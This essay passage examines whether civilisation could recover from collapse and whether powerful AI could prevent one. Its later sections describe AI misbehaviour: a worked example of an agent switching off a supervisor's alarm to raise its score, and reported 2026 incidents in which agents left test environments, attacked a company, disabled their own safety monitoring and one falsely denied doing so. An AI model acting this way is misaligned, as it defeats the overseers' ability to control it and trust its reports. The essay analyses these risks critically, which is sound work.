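### What the estimates rest on

Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. To get there, she first asks how long it might take farmers to industrialise if history ran again. She uses an average of 10,000 years, or 90,000 if the British were very lucky. She then considers how much faster or slower survivors would be:

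| What would change | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the original process. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls "very speculative". Without it, the range falls to between 0.5 and 9 times the original speed, so recovery could take nearly twice as long.

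The last step is to estimate the chance that people would recover before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, wiped them out. If recovery would take *R* years on average, and natural extinction would take *E* years on average, this chance is *E*/(*E* + *R*). If *E* is 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, and *R* is 30,000 years, the chance is about 97%. If *E* is 14,000 years, a very cautious limit based on our own species alone, it is 32%.

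This calculation assumes that only natural extinction can stop recovery. A coal shortage can delay recovery but not prevent it, and there are no further nuclear wars. The 97% is therefore the chance that no natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, wipes people out before they recover, assuming they are able to recover, and it gives little evidence about whether they are.

Other estimates are less well supported. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks humanity would regain its present population and productivity within 20,000 years because past growth depended little on natural resources. The essay points out that growth might still need some minimum of resources, since it would be impossible with none. It also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the risk of permanent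 failure after a nuclear war that killed most of humanity is "on the lower end".

Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century indirectly reflect his confidence in recovery. He puts the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 and the risk from misaligned AI at about 1 in 10. Arepo infers that Ord expects people to recover from most nuclear catastrophes, because Ord presumably doesn't think nuclear catastrophes are a hundred times less likely than AI ones. For example, if nuclear war had a 2% chance of causing a global collapse, Ord's figure would imply that at most one such collapse in 20 would be permanent.

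Recovery seems more likely than not, given how few survivors it needs and how much they would inherit. But these estimates don't justify dismissing a 10% or 20% chance of failure.

### A simulation of ten futures

A computer model can at least show how the length of a collapse depends on what people have left. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. They wanted to know how much of that time a civilisation would be technologically active, partly because astronomers can detect alien civilisations more easily while they are active. The model works as follows:

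1. In each active year, technology grows by a fixed amount and people use up a fixed amount of resources.
2. Civilisation collapses when the resources run out. In some scenarios it can also collapse in any year through an outside shock, with a fixed probability of up to 0.5%.
3. Civilisation then lies dormant for a set period, usually several decades.
4. It restarts with a set share of its original resources, called the recovery fraction.

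They ran each scenario 200 times with slightly different numbers. Seven of the ten collapsed in every run. The most frequent collapses, nearly ten on average, came in a scenario of authoritarian rule and scarce resources. Some of the other results were:

| Scenario | Average number of collapses | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age; Out of Eden (both with abundant resources) | 0 | 100% |
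| Transhumanism | None in about two-thirds of runs | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina (aggressive technological expansion) | About 1.5 | 91% |
| Ouroboros (repeated collapse and regrowth) | About 2 | 87% |
| Restoration (rebuilding after an earlier collapse) | About 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land (a low-impact, ecologically limited society) | About 6.6 | 38% |

Living with the Land does badly because Blanco and colleagues gave it the highest resource use of all ten scenarios. Its result therefore doesn't necessarily count against Cochet, even though it sounds like the villages he hopes for. It starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After a century of dormancy, it restarts with 10% of its original resources, or 60 units, which last 24 years. It then repeats this cycle of dormancy and recovery, and is active for about 384 of the 1,000 years.

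By the same arithmetic, halving resource use would double every active period and raise the total active time to about 624 years. Raising the recovery fraction from 10% to 80% would lengthen each active period after the first from 24 years to 192, for a total of about 700. That is why these two numbers usually had the largest effects when Blanco and colleagues varied one number at a time. In the scenario with the most frequent outside shocks, the yearly chance of a shock mattered more.

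The ranking also depends on the range of values tested for each parameter. Resource use varied 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5 units a year, but the recovery fraction varied only eightfold. In Living with the Land, cutting the dormant period from 100 years to 5 would raise active time to about 870 years, which is longer than with the better recovery fraction.

Blanco and colleagues say that they assumed, rather than observed, their values for how deep collapses are and how people recover from them. The equations include several more assumptions. Every collapsed civilisation in the model restarts, so the model can't provide evidence about whether a real one would. Each restart brings back the same share of the original resources, so a tenth recovery is as easy as a second. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up no resources and face no shocks, so they can't collapse.

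Blanco and colleagues sensibly recommend seed vaults and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, but the share of technology surviving a collapse had a negligible effect on their results. The strangest omission from their equations is any way for better technology to help people find resources, use less of them or rebuild faster. The result therefore gives no reason to think that saving books is unimportant.

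### Whether a collapse would buy time

Some people hope that a collapse would at least delay dangerous technology. *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a question posted on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a scenario in which engineered diseases bring down civilisation this decade without wiping out humanity, and set AI back by many decades. The question is whether this would prevent a much worse disaster or only postpone it by a century.

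*Collapse Might Not Be Desirable*, a partly ironic essay on the same site, gives reasons against trying to cause a collapse. But in the comments its author suggests when one would be desirable for a person who cares mainly about the far future. The condition uses three probabilities:

- *a*: the chance of an existential catastrophe this century if there is no collapse
- *b*: the chance that civilisation never recovers from a collapse
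- *c*: the chance that a recovered society is better organised than ours to deal with dangerous technology

The suggestion is that collapse looks desirable if *a* is greater than *b* and *c* is above 50%. This sounds reasonable, but it leaves out the risk that the recovered society destroys itself anyway. Call that risk *a′*. Without a collapse, the chance of coming through safely is 1 − *a*. With one, people have to recover and then survive the second attempt, so the chance is (1 − *b*)(1 − *a′*). Collapse improves the odds only if

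(1 − *b*)(1 − *a′*) > 1 − *a*, which means *a′* < (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, the risk on the second attempt must be below about 11%, which is little more than half the risk we face now.

A collapse can easily meet the looser condition and still make things worse. Suppose *a* and *b* are unchanged, and the recovered society has a 60% chance of being better organised, with a risk of 10%, and a 40% chance of being worse organised, with a risk of 30%. The average risk on the second attempt is then 18%. The chance of coming through is 0.9 × 0.82, or about 74%, compared with 80% without a collapse.

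| Risk without a collapse (*a*) | Chance of never recovering (*b*) | Collapse improves the odds only if the second risk (*a′*) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | Impossible |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 90% | 10% | 89% |

If the second attempt is exactly as dangerous as the first, a collapse can't improve the odds.

The argument is strongest in the last row. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone could accept quite a high chance of permanent collapse in exchange for a slightly safer second attempt. But they would still need a reason to expect that attempt to be safer. If AI is dangerous because it is very hard to make a superintelligence do what people want, it will probably be just as hard in 500 years, and the survivors may have done no research on it in the meantime. Anyone making this argument should also use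 the value of *a* that people could achieve by other means, such as regulation or the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

The inequality also leaves out the deaths the collapse causes. Suppose *a* is 20%, *b* is 1% and *a′* is 10%. Humanity's chance of long-term survival rises from 80% to 89%. But if the collapse kills half of the 8 billion people alive, 4 billion die for certain, whereas a 20% risk of extinction without the collapse means 1.6 billion deaths on average. Everyone now alive would probably be dead before the second attempt, so they wouldn't benefit from its greater safety. On a person-affecting view that counts only their deaths, the collapse is better only if the risk of extinction it removes is larger than the share of people it kills.

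Deliberately causing a collapse would also be mass murder, and it might not go as planned. *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable* describes a hypothetical virus that is intended to kill 95% of people but mutates and kills 99.9%. A virus that killed too few people could leave angry governments racing to build AI as a weapon.

### Values and institutions after a collapse

A second attempt would be safer if survivors were wiser, more peaceful or better governed than we are. *Collapse Might Not Be Desirable* offers one reason to hope so. Ideas about rights and cruelty might survive a collapse better than power stations and global trade, so people could continue to make moral progress while technology did not advance. Rodriguez observes that religions and political traditions have lasted for millennia, much longer than most tools.

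The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests further possibilities. A shared disaster can bring enemies together, and governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War partly to prevent a third world war. People who had suffered might take future suffering more seriously, and slower growth might give them more time to think about new technologies before using them.

But the same essay gives stronger reasons to expect the opposite. It calls a catastrophe a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. Today's democracies are unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards, so a new roll is more likely to produce a worse society than a better one. The First World War also led to the Second, even though people had just seen how terrible a world war was. Hungry and frightened people have less energy to care about the suffering of others. Wars also encourage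 governments to develop weapons quickly and take risks to get them first, and the United States built the atomic bomb in such a race.

An optimist could answer that only fairly free and cooperative societies can become technologically advanced, so any civilisation that recovered would have decent institutions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that societies need inclusive institutions to keep innovating once they reach the technological frontier. According to the essay, this may be partly true, but China is an advanced country that isn't a democracy. Military competition would push survivors to regain technology whether or not they regained democracy. Chance would also partly determine which governments survived, and a small elite with a well-stocked bunker might outlast every elected parliament.

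Even if survivors remembered what technology had done and refused to rebuild it, Rodriguez doubts that their refusal would last. Every group would have to refuse for centuries, while any group that gave in would gain better weapons, medicine and harvests. This is part of her case that people would recover, but it also weakens the hope that a collapse would keep dangerous technology away. Books that helped survivors make penicillin might also help them make biological weapons.

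Survivors could turn out better than us, but there is no good reason to expect them to be nearly twice as safe.

### A new time of perils for each civilisation

Many longtermists think humanity is in a time of perils, a period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent it. A civilisation that recovered would have to go through one too, and Arepo tries to estimate how likely it would be to get through.

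He dates the present time of perils from 1945, the year of the first nuclear explosions, and assumes that it will end when people settle other star systems. If the yearly risk of collapse is *r*, and *N* years remain until then, the chance of avoiding collapse is (1 − *r*)^*N*. Poorer ores and scarcer fuel would slow technological progress, so each later civilisation would spend longer in danger. If progress were a quarter as fast, *N* would be four times as large.

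In one of his versions, the first time of perils lasts 155 years, and we have already survived 80 of them. The third column below applies his formula to a second attempt that isn't slowed down.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Our chance now, with 75 years left | Second attempt, equally fast | Second attempt, taking 1.4 times as long | Second attempt, taking 4 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 86% | 80% | 54% |
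| 0.3% | 80% | 63% | 52% | 16% |
| 1.6% | 30% | 8% | 3% | Almost 0 |

Even a second civilisation that developed as fast as ours would have worse odds than we do, because it would start from the beginning while we are already about halfway through. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, our chance of failure is 20%, and the second civilisation's would be 37%. With these figures, a collapse wouldn't improve the odds even if recovery were certain.

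However, these calculations assume the risk is the same every year. If most of the danger comes from one transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence, we can infer little from having survived the past 80 years, and a longer second attempt need not be more dangerous. Scarcity might also slow weapons development along with everything else. And people might become safe without leaving the solar system, by agreeing to control the most dangerous technologies.

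The amount of slowing is also very uncertain. Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested that later civilisations might have it as easy as ours, or easier, because of the refined material left behind. Arepo answers that this material is a one-time gain, while each new civilisation has to dig deeper than the last. He admits that he can't estimate the slowing even to within a factor of ten, and calls for more research.

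The slowing also determines how much further attempts would improve humanity's chance of success. Suppose every failure is a collapse from which people recover. If each attempt had a 63% chance of success, three attempts would bring the overall chance of success to about 95%. But if our chance is 80% and the next civilisation's is 16%, the second attempt raises the overall chance only to about 83%.

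## What powerful AI could and could not do to prevent collapse

A civilisation that rebuilt itself after a collapse might well face a longer and riskier time of perils than ours, so people have good reason to try to prevent the collapse. AI optimists propose building powerful AI and using it to address the shortages, diseases and conflicts that could cause one.

### The optimistic case

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

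His main reason is that a few inventive people make most of the important discoveries, often without much money. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. More ingenuity might have shortened the wait. The example is a little too convenient, because we remember the ideas that could have come sooner and forget the ones that failed for lack of a good experiment. But people were probably slow to make other discoveries too.

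Amodei expects powerful AI to bring several benefits that would make a collapse less likely, including better crops, more efficient food supply chains, cheaper clean energy and vaccines that are easier to distribute. Much like a new fuel, AI that made research ten times as productive would also help with Tainter's problem that each new solution takes more resources than the last.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people intended could advise governments on the consequences of very large decisions, help them avoid war and counter new biological weapons. But he thinks that if AI systems just short of that level changed death rates dramatically, they would more likely raise them. People could use such systems to make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, and competition over the systems could start a major war. The protection might therefore come only after a period of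 extra danger.

Some longtermists go further and argue that humanity can't leave its time of perils without advanced AI:

1. Until people can control engineered diseases, ecological breakdown and asteroids, they face some risk of catastrophe every year.
2. These problems are too complex for people to solve without advanced AI.
3. Therefore, humanity will remain in danger until it builds advanced AI.

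The second step is doubtful. Without powerful AI, people eradicated smallpox and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. The argument is stronger for engineered diseases, which may be harder to control than smallpox because an attacker can design them to get around existing vaccines. But even if all three steps are right, they are only a reason to build advanced AI eventually, and they don't settle whether to build it in 10 years or 100.

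### What blocks a remedy

Amodei doesn't think intelligence can solve everything. More intelligence helps little when something else is the limit, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can be the limit: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

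For the causes of collapse, it is simpler to ask whether people lack knowledge, lack equipment and time, or fail to agree and act.

| What blocks the remedy | Example | What AI could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Crops that need less fertiliser | Promising genes and better experiments | Growing seasons, seed, and farmers willing to plant it |
| Too little equipment and time | Rebuilding a power grid | Repair plans and early warning of faults | Transformers, copper and repair crews |
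| Failure to agree and act | Climate and arms treaties | Cheaper clean energy and better monitoring | Willingness to pay or to give up an advantage |

### New crops

Wheat that could get nitrogen from the air, as beans do with the help of bacteria, would reduce farmers' dependence on synthetic fertiliser and the risk of the food system collapsing. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to make it. AI could help a great deal by suggesting genes, predicting what they would do and choosing the most informative experiments.

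But plants still take time to grow. Suppose a breeding project takes 20 years, with 14 spent on ideas, analysis and mistakes and 6 on growing successive generations. Even if AI eliminated the 14 years, the project would still take 6, making it only about three times as fast. For AI to make research ten times as fast, unavoidable waiting must account for no more than a tenth of the research's current length. Amodei answers that AI could run many experiments at once and invent quicker methods. That is plausible for cells in a dish, but breeders will still want to test wheat over several summers.

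Farmers would then need seed. If breeders start with 10 kilograms and each kilogram they sow yields 30, they will have about 243,000 tons after five harvests, enough to sow roughly 1% of the world's wheat land. After a sixth harvest, they will have enough for about a third. A new crop is therefore a good remedy for a danger that grows over decades, such as climate change, but it can't replace a harvest that fails this year.

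### A broken power grid

The AI industry's difficulties show how little intelligence helps when equipment is short. Five technology companies with some of the best AI in the world invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Yet the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a scramble for grid connections, chips and electrical equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the agency expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

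A country rebuilding its grid after a war would have the same problem. Suppose it has lost 60 large transformers, has 10 spares and can buy 20 a year. It would need two and a half years to replace them all. If AI found a way to reroute power so that the country had to replace only 40, the work would take one and a half years. That would save many lives, but the country would still have a damaged grid during that time.

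AI would also need electricity. Data centres have backup generators, but these need fuel deliveries. The IEA also notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones. AI is more useful before a grid fails, when it can detect a transformer that is about to break or help engineers send more power through existing lines. With enough time, it might also design factories and robots that make spare parts cheaply. Amodei expects AI to find ways around physical limits eventually, but a collapsing society may not have that long.

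### Climate and arms agreements

AI could make some agreements unnecessary. In the earlier example, a selfish government wouldn't spend a dollar on emission cuts that prevented only 3 cents of damage at home, but it would pay for the same cuts if research lowered their cost to 2 cents. Amodei similarly says that AI could answer many objections to climate action by making it much cheaper.

Even with cheaper technology, governments must agree on who pays to remove carbon dioxide from the air, because removal will always cost something and most of the benefit goes to other countries. People can also reject technology that works. Amodei gives the example of nuclear power, which he thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back.

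Arms control is harder, because each side can use AI against the other. Suppose a government gains 10 units by secretly breaking a treaty but loses 20 if it is caught. If inspectors catch one violation in five, cheating gains 4 units on average. If AI analysis of satellite images helps them catch one in two, cheating loses 5 units on average, and the treaty may hold. But if the government uses AI to hide its weapons factories and the detection rate falls back to one in five, cheating again gains 4 units on average.

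### Amodei's doubts about peace and governance

Amodei expects AI to reduce disease and poverty, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour peace or democracy in the same way. It could help dictators produce propaganda and watch their citizens. He therefore proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use this lead to become militarily superior and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it.

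If this worked, it might prevent some wars. It could also start one, because a nuclear-armed state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Amodei acknowledges that the plan would be very difficult and would require extraordinarily wise decisions.

Within countries, he hopes that AI could make courts fairer, help citizens find compromises and make sure people receive the public services they are entitled to. This might give people more reason to support their state, which could make it less fragile. But he is much less confident about these ideas than about medicine, and he admits they may be unrealistic. AI could worsen the rivalry among elites that Turchin describes if it replaced managers and lawyers while just as many graduates still hoped for those jobs.

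In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will give us. Fortune (2026) points out that the essay is also good marketing, because many of the steps Anthropic takes to make its AI safe also make it more reliable for business customers. That is a reason to be careful with his promises and even some of his warnings. There is less reason to doubt his admission that AI may not bring peace, because it doesn't help Anthropic sell anything.

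### What AI has achieved so far

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of AI's best-tested scientific successes. In a 2020 contest, it predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and it came close to the laboratories' accuracy for most of the proteins. Two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei considers it a proof of principle but calls it a narrow tool in a narrow field.

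In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's at the company's request. AI has since gone well beyond school mathematics, but independent checking matters just as much for harder results. Checking is also easier in mathematics than in politics, because a computer can check every line of a formal proof and nobody can check a plan for preventing a war that way.

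Software gives better evidence of what happens when people use AI in ordinary work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. Developers who adopted all three produced much more code, but the increase shrank at each stage on the way to a finished product:

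| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. A simplified version of their model shows how strong the limit can be. If *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the amount of human review, both measured relative to their old levels and given equal weight, then

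output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* doubles and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 21%. If *A* rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. If both double, output doubles.

They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may need more time to find them.

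The study has not been peer reviewed, and it leaves out software that companies make for their own use. Developers also chose whether to adopt AI, although Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were already becoming more productive than the others. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that agents working on their own can't release software, so the study has no estimate of their effect on releases.

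Other studies found smaller gains. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a 3.6% increase by the end of 2024, all from experienced programmers. Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. The tools have improved quickly since the earliest studies, so none of these figures is a reliable guide to what powerful AI will do.

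The bottleneck would also limit efforts to prevent collapse. A laboratory that designed 17 times as many vaccines would still have the same clinics to test them in. Governments could pay for more clinics, and software companies could move people from writing code to reviewing it. AI may also learn to do more of the later work. But faster research won't give society much more protection if the later stages stay the same.

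### Electricity used and energy saved

AI's demand for electricity is growing fast but is still fairly small on a world scale. According to the IEA, data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and will use about 3% in 2030. Their annual use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours to about 950, which is slightly more than Japan uses now. These figures include data centres that mostly do work other than AI. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from all data centres grew by 17% that year, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole.

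The energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. Using AI to answer every ordinary internet search with simple text would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But making videos or running AI agents on long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple answer, and people are increasingly using AI for both.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that people and businesses consume. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what data centres are likely to use in 2030.

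This comparison is too favourable to AI. The savings depend on energy companies adopting AI, and many lack the skills and data to do so. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and the slower reform of the systems around it. Economic growth could also cancel the savings. The IEA expects growth from AI to raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. AI could therefore either increase or reduce total energy use, and the IEA thinks energy policy will matter much more than AI-driven growth.

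### "Pollute now, solve later"

Some AI enthusiasts think a rise in emissions would be worth it anyway. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued for going all in on AI data centres because we won't meet our climate goals in any case. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will not stop dangerous climate change by present means.
2. Superintelligence could stop it.
3. Building data centres faster will bring superintelligence sooner, although it will also raise emissions.
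4. Therefore, people should accept the extra emissions.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosopher's draft paper, calls relying on AI to prevent collapse an unacceptable gamble. One of its objections is that intelligence isn't a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are each good at different things, and an AI system that is excellent with language may lack scientific creativity or social skill. A system with every possible ability might take too long to build and run, while a more limited one might lack the ability the problem requires.

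This objection is only partly convincing. AI doesn't need every human ability to be useful. AlphaFold, for example, predicted the shapes of proteins without any social skills, and a system that was good only at chemistry might still invent a much better battery. The philosopher also relies on evidence about the weaknesses of AI systems from 2024 and earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

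The objection about cooperation is stronger. Climate change is hard to stop partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would need to work, be morally acceptable and arrive in time, and the philosopher warns that there may be no such solution. Even if there is one, governments might reject it, as they have rejected good advice from human experts.

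Let *g* be the harm from the extra emissions, *B* the harm that superintelligence would prevent if it arrived in time, and *q* the amount by which the extra emissions raise the chance that it does. The gamble prevents more harm than it causes, on average, only if *qB* is greater than *g*. If someone is 90% sure that superintelligence will solve climate change, and the chance would have been 89% without the extra emissions, *q* is one percentage point, not 90%.

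Suppose climate change would do 100 units of harm, and superintelligence would prevent 50 of them:

| What people accept while they wait | Extra harm | The gamble pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than |
|---|---|---|
| The emissions from data centres | 1 unit | 2 percentage points |
| Giving up half of all planned emission cuts | 30 units | 60 percentage points |

The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tons of emissions in 2035, around 1% of current emissions from the world's energy use. The philosopher therefore exaggerates in suggesting that trying to build superintelligence could cause human extinction through climate change. If *q* is more than a few points, the first gamble might even be reasonable on climate grounds alone. But companies could avoid much of this harm by using clean power, so they should first have to show that waiting for it would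 cause a serious delay.

The second gamble is far worse, and Schmidt's reasoning encourages it. If people believe that climate goals are hopeless and that AI will solve the problem later, they have less reason to clean up the power stations, cars and factories that cause nearly all the other emissions. If superintelligence then arrived late or governments ignored its advice, people would face a hotter climate with less time to adapt.

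## The dangers that reliance on powerful AI adds

Even if a superintelligence arrived in time and governments wanted its help, it might not do what they asked. AI could also do serious harm while working as intended. People could gradually lose their influence over the economy and government, a few people could use AI to dominate everyone else, or society could become unable to function without it.

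### Misaligned systems that escape control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. It doesn't require hatred or consciousness. Suppose a company trains an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to maximize its score, and awards 100 points for a finished job. If a supervisor has a 10% chance of stopping the job halfway, the agent's expected score is 90. If the agent can cut that chance to 1% by switching off the supervisor's alarm, its expected score rises to 99. The company could subtract 50 points for touching the alarm, but only if it foresaw the problem and could detect the tampering.

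Yudkowsky and Soares take this reasoning much further. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write an AI system's aims line by line. They train the system until it behaves well, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training.
2. A superintelligence would therefore probably have aims that nobody intended.
3. Whatever those aims were, it could achieve them better with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch it off.
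4. It would be able to take what it needed, and everyone would die as a result.
5. People could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would be left to try again.

If this is right, superintelligence can't rescue civilisation. Yudkowsky argues in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that people who rush to build it will get none of its benefits, because it will kill the sick people it was meant to cure. He and Soares think it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but they reject the idea that the choice is "now or never". They say someone who feels unwell at high altitude should look for a path down instead of jumping off a cliff. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to build superintelligence despite agreeing that it would probably kill everyone. It won't persuade people who think that outcome is unlikely, who mostly dispute steps 2 to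 4.

Being good at achieving an aim does not by itself make the aim good, as talented criminals show. This weakens one reply to step 2, that a superintelligence would be wise enough to reject destructive aims. Step 3 is more open to doubt. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine what would have to go wrong at each stage of an AI disaster. They accept that resources and continued operation could help a system pursue its aims, but deny that every capable system must seek power. Whether a system does so depends on how people build and limit it.

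They also think step 4 needs a separate argument because, much as Rodriguez argues, scattered groups of people could survive even if global institutions failed. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence, unlike a plague, could search for the survivors.

Small disagreements about how likely each step is can add up to a large one about whether they are all true. If steps 2, 3 and 4 each have a 90% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance that all three are true is 73%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance falls to 12.5%. Nobody has a way to measure these chances for a system that does not yet exist.

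### What happened in 2026

AI agents have already exceeded their instructions. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environments and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed several more incidents from the summer, in which agents searching US government websites did things nobody had asked them to do. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents do not seem to have exposed any secrets, but OpenAI warned the agencies involved.

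Within hours of that disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

On 20 October, OpenAI reported that two agents had disabled or weakened the company's safety monitoring during coding jobs, and that one had then falsely denied it. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company does not yet know whether its models tend to evade monitoring or whether these agents were merely overzealous in following instructions. OpenAI is developing tests for such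 a tendency.

These incidents are good evidence that today's safeguards do not reliably keep agents within their limits, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. None of the reports describes an attempt to gain lasting power, and OpenAI was still able to stop training. But when an agent disables a monitor, the people who rely on it lose its protection, whatever the agent's reason. Even rare failures matter if agents do enough jobs. If agents disabled their monitors in one job in a million, and companies ran 10 million jobs a day, it would happen ten times a day.

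### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any AI system escaping. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. States also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so neither can neglect people entirely. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%.

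AI could remove this need in several steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. People earn less and so have less to spend, which gives companies less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and use AI to replace officials and police, so they need less cooperation from citizens.
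4. AI supplies more of people's news, entertainment and even companionship, which makes it harder for them to recognise what is happening and organise against it.
5. The companies that profit use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and this speeds up the earlier steps.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't tax its people has less need to listen to them. Suppose a school programme costs a government 10 units and raises people's wages by 40. With an income tax of 30%, the government gets 12 units back, so even a selfish government will pay for the schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling raises wages by only 10 units, the government gets back 3, and a selfish government will close the schools.

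In this way, AI could cause the institutional failure it was meant to fix. A government might adopt AI because its courts are slow and its tax office is corrupt. Services might improve, and crime might fall. But over time fewer officials would understand the AI's decisions well enough to correct them, and citizens would have less power to demand corrections. Kemp's concern that domination makes societies fragile would then apply even to a government that looked efficient.

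In the worst case, people could go hungry in a rich economy. Suppose a family earns 100 units and spends 50 on food and housing. Its income doubles to 200, but AI companies' demand for land and energy makes food and housing five times as expensive. These now cost 250 units, more than the family earns. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic needs. If this happened to most people and they had no way to make the economy provide for them, their society would have collapsed, even if it produced more than ever.

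Such a system might also last longer than past oppressive states, which depended on human labour and so could not fail people indefinitely. Kemp thinks many peasants were better off after their rulers fell, but a state that doesn't need human labour might never fall.

### Harms that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulating risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario, in which manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights worsen one another until society collapses irreversibly.

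The final shock need not be unusually large, as with the barbarian attacks on Rome. After years of manipulation, cyberattacks and unemployment, society might collapse in a financial crisis it would once have withstood. Anyone who looked only at the crisis might miss AI's role.

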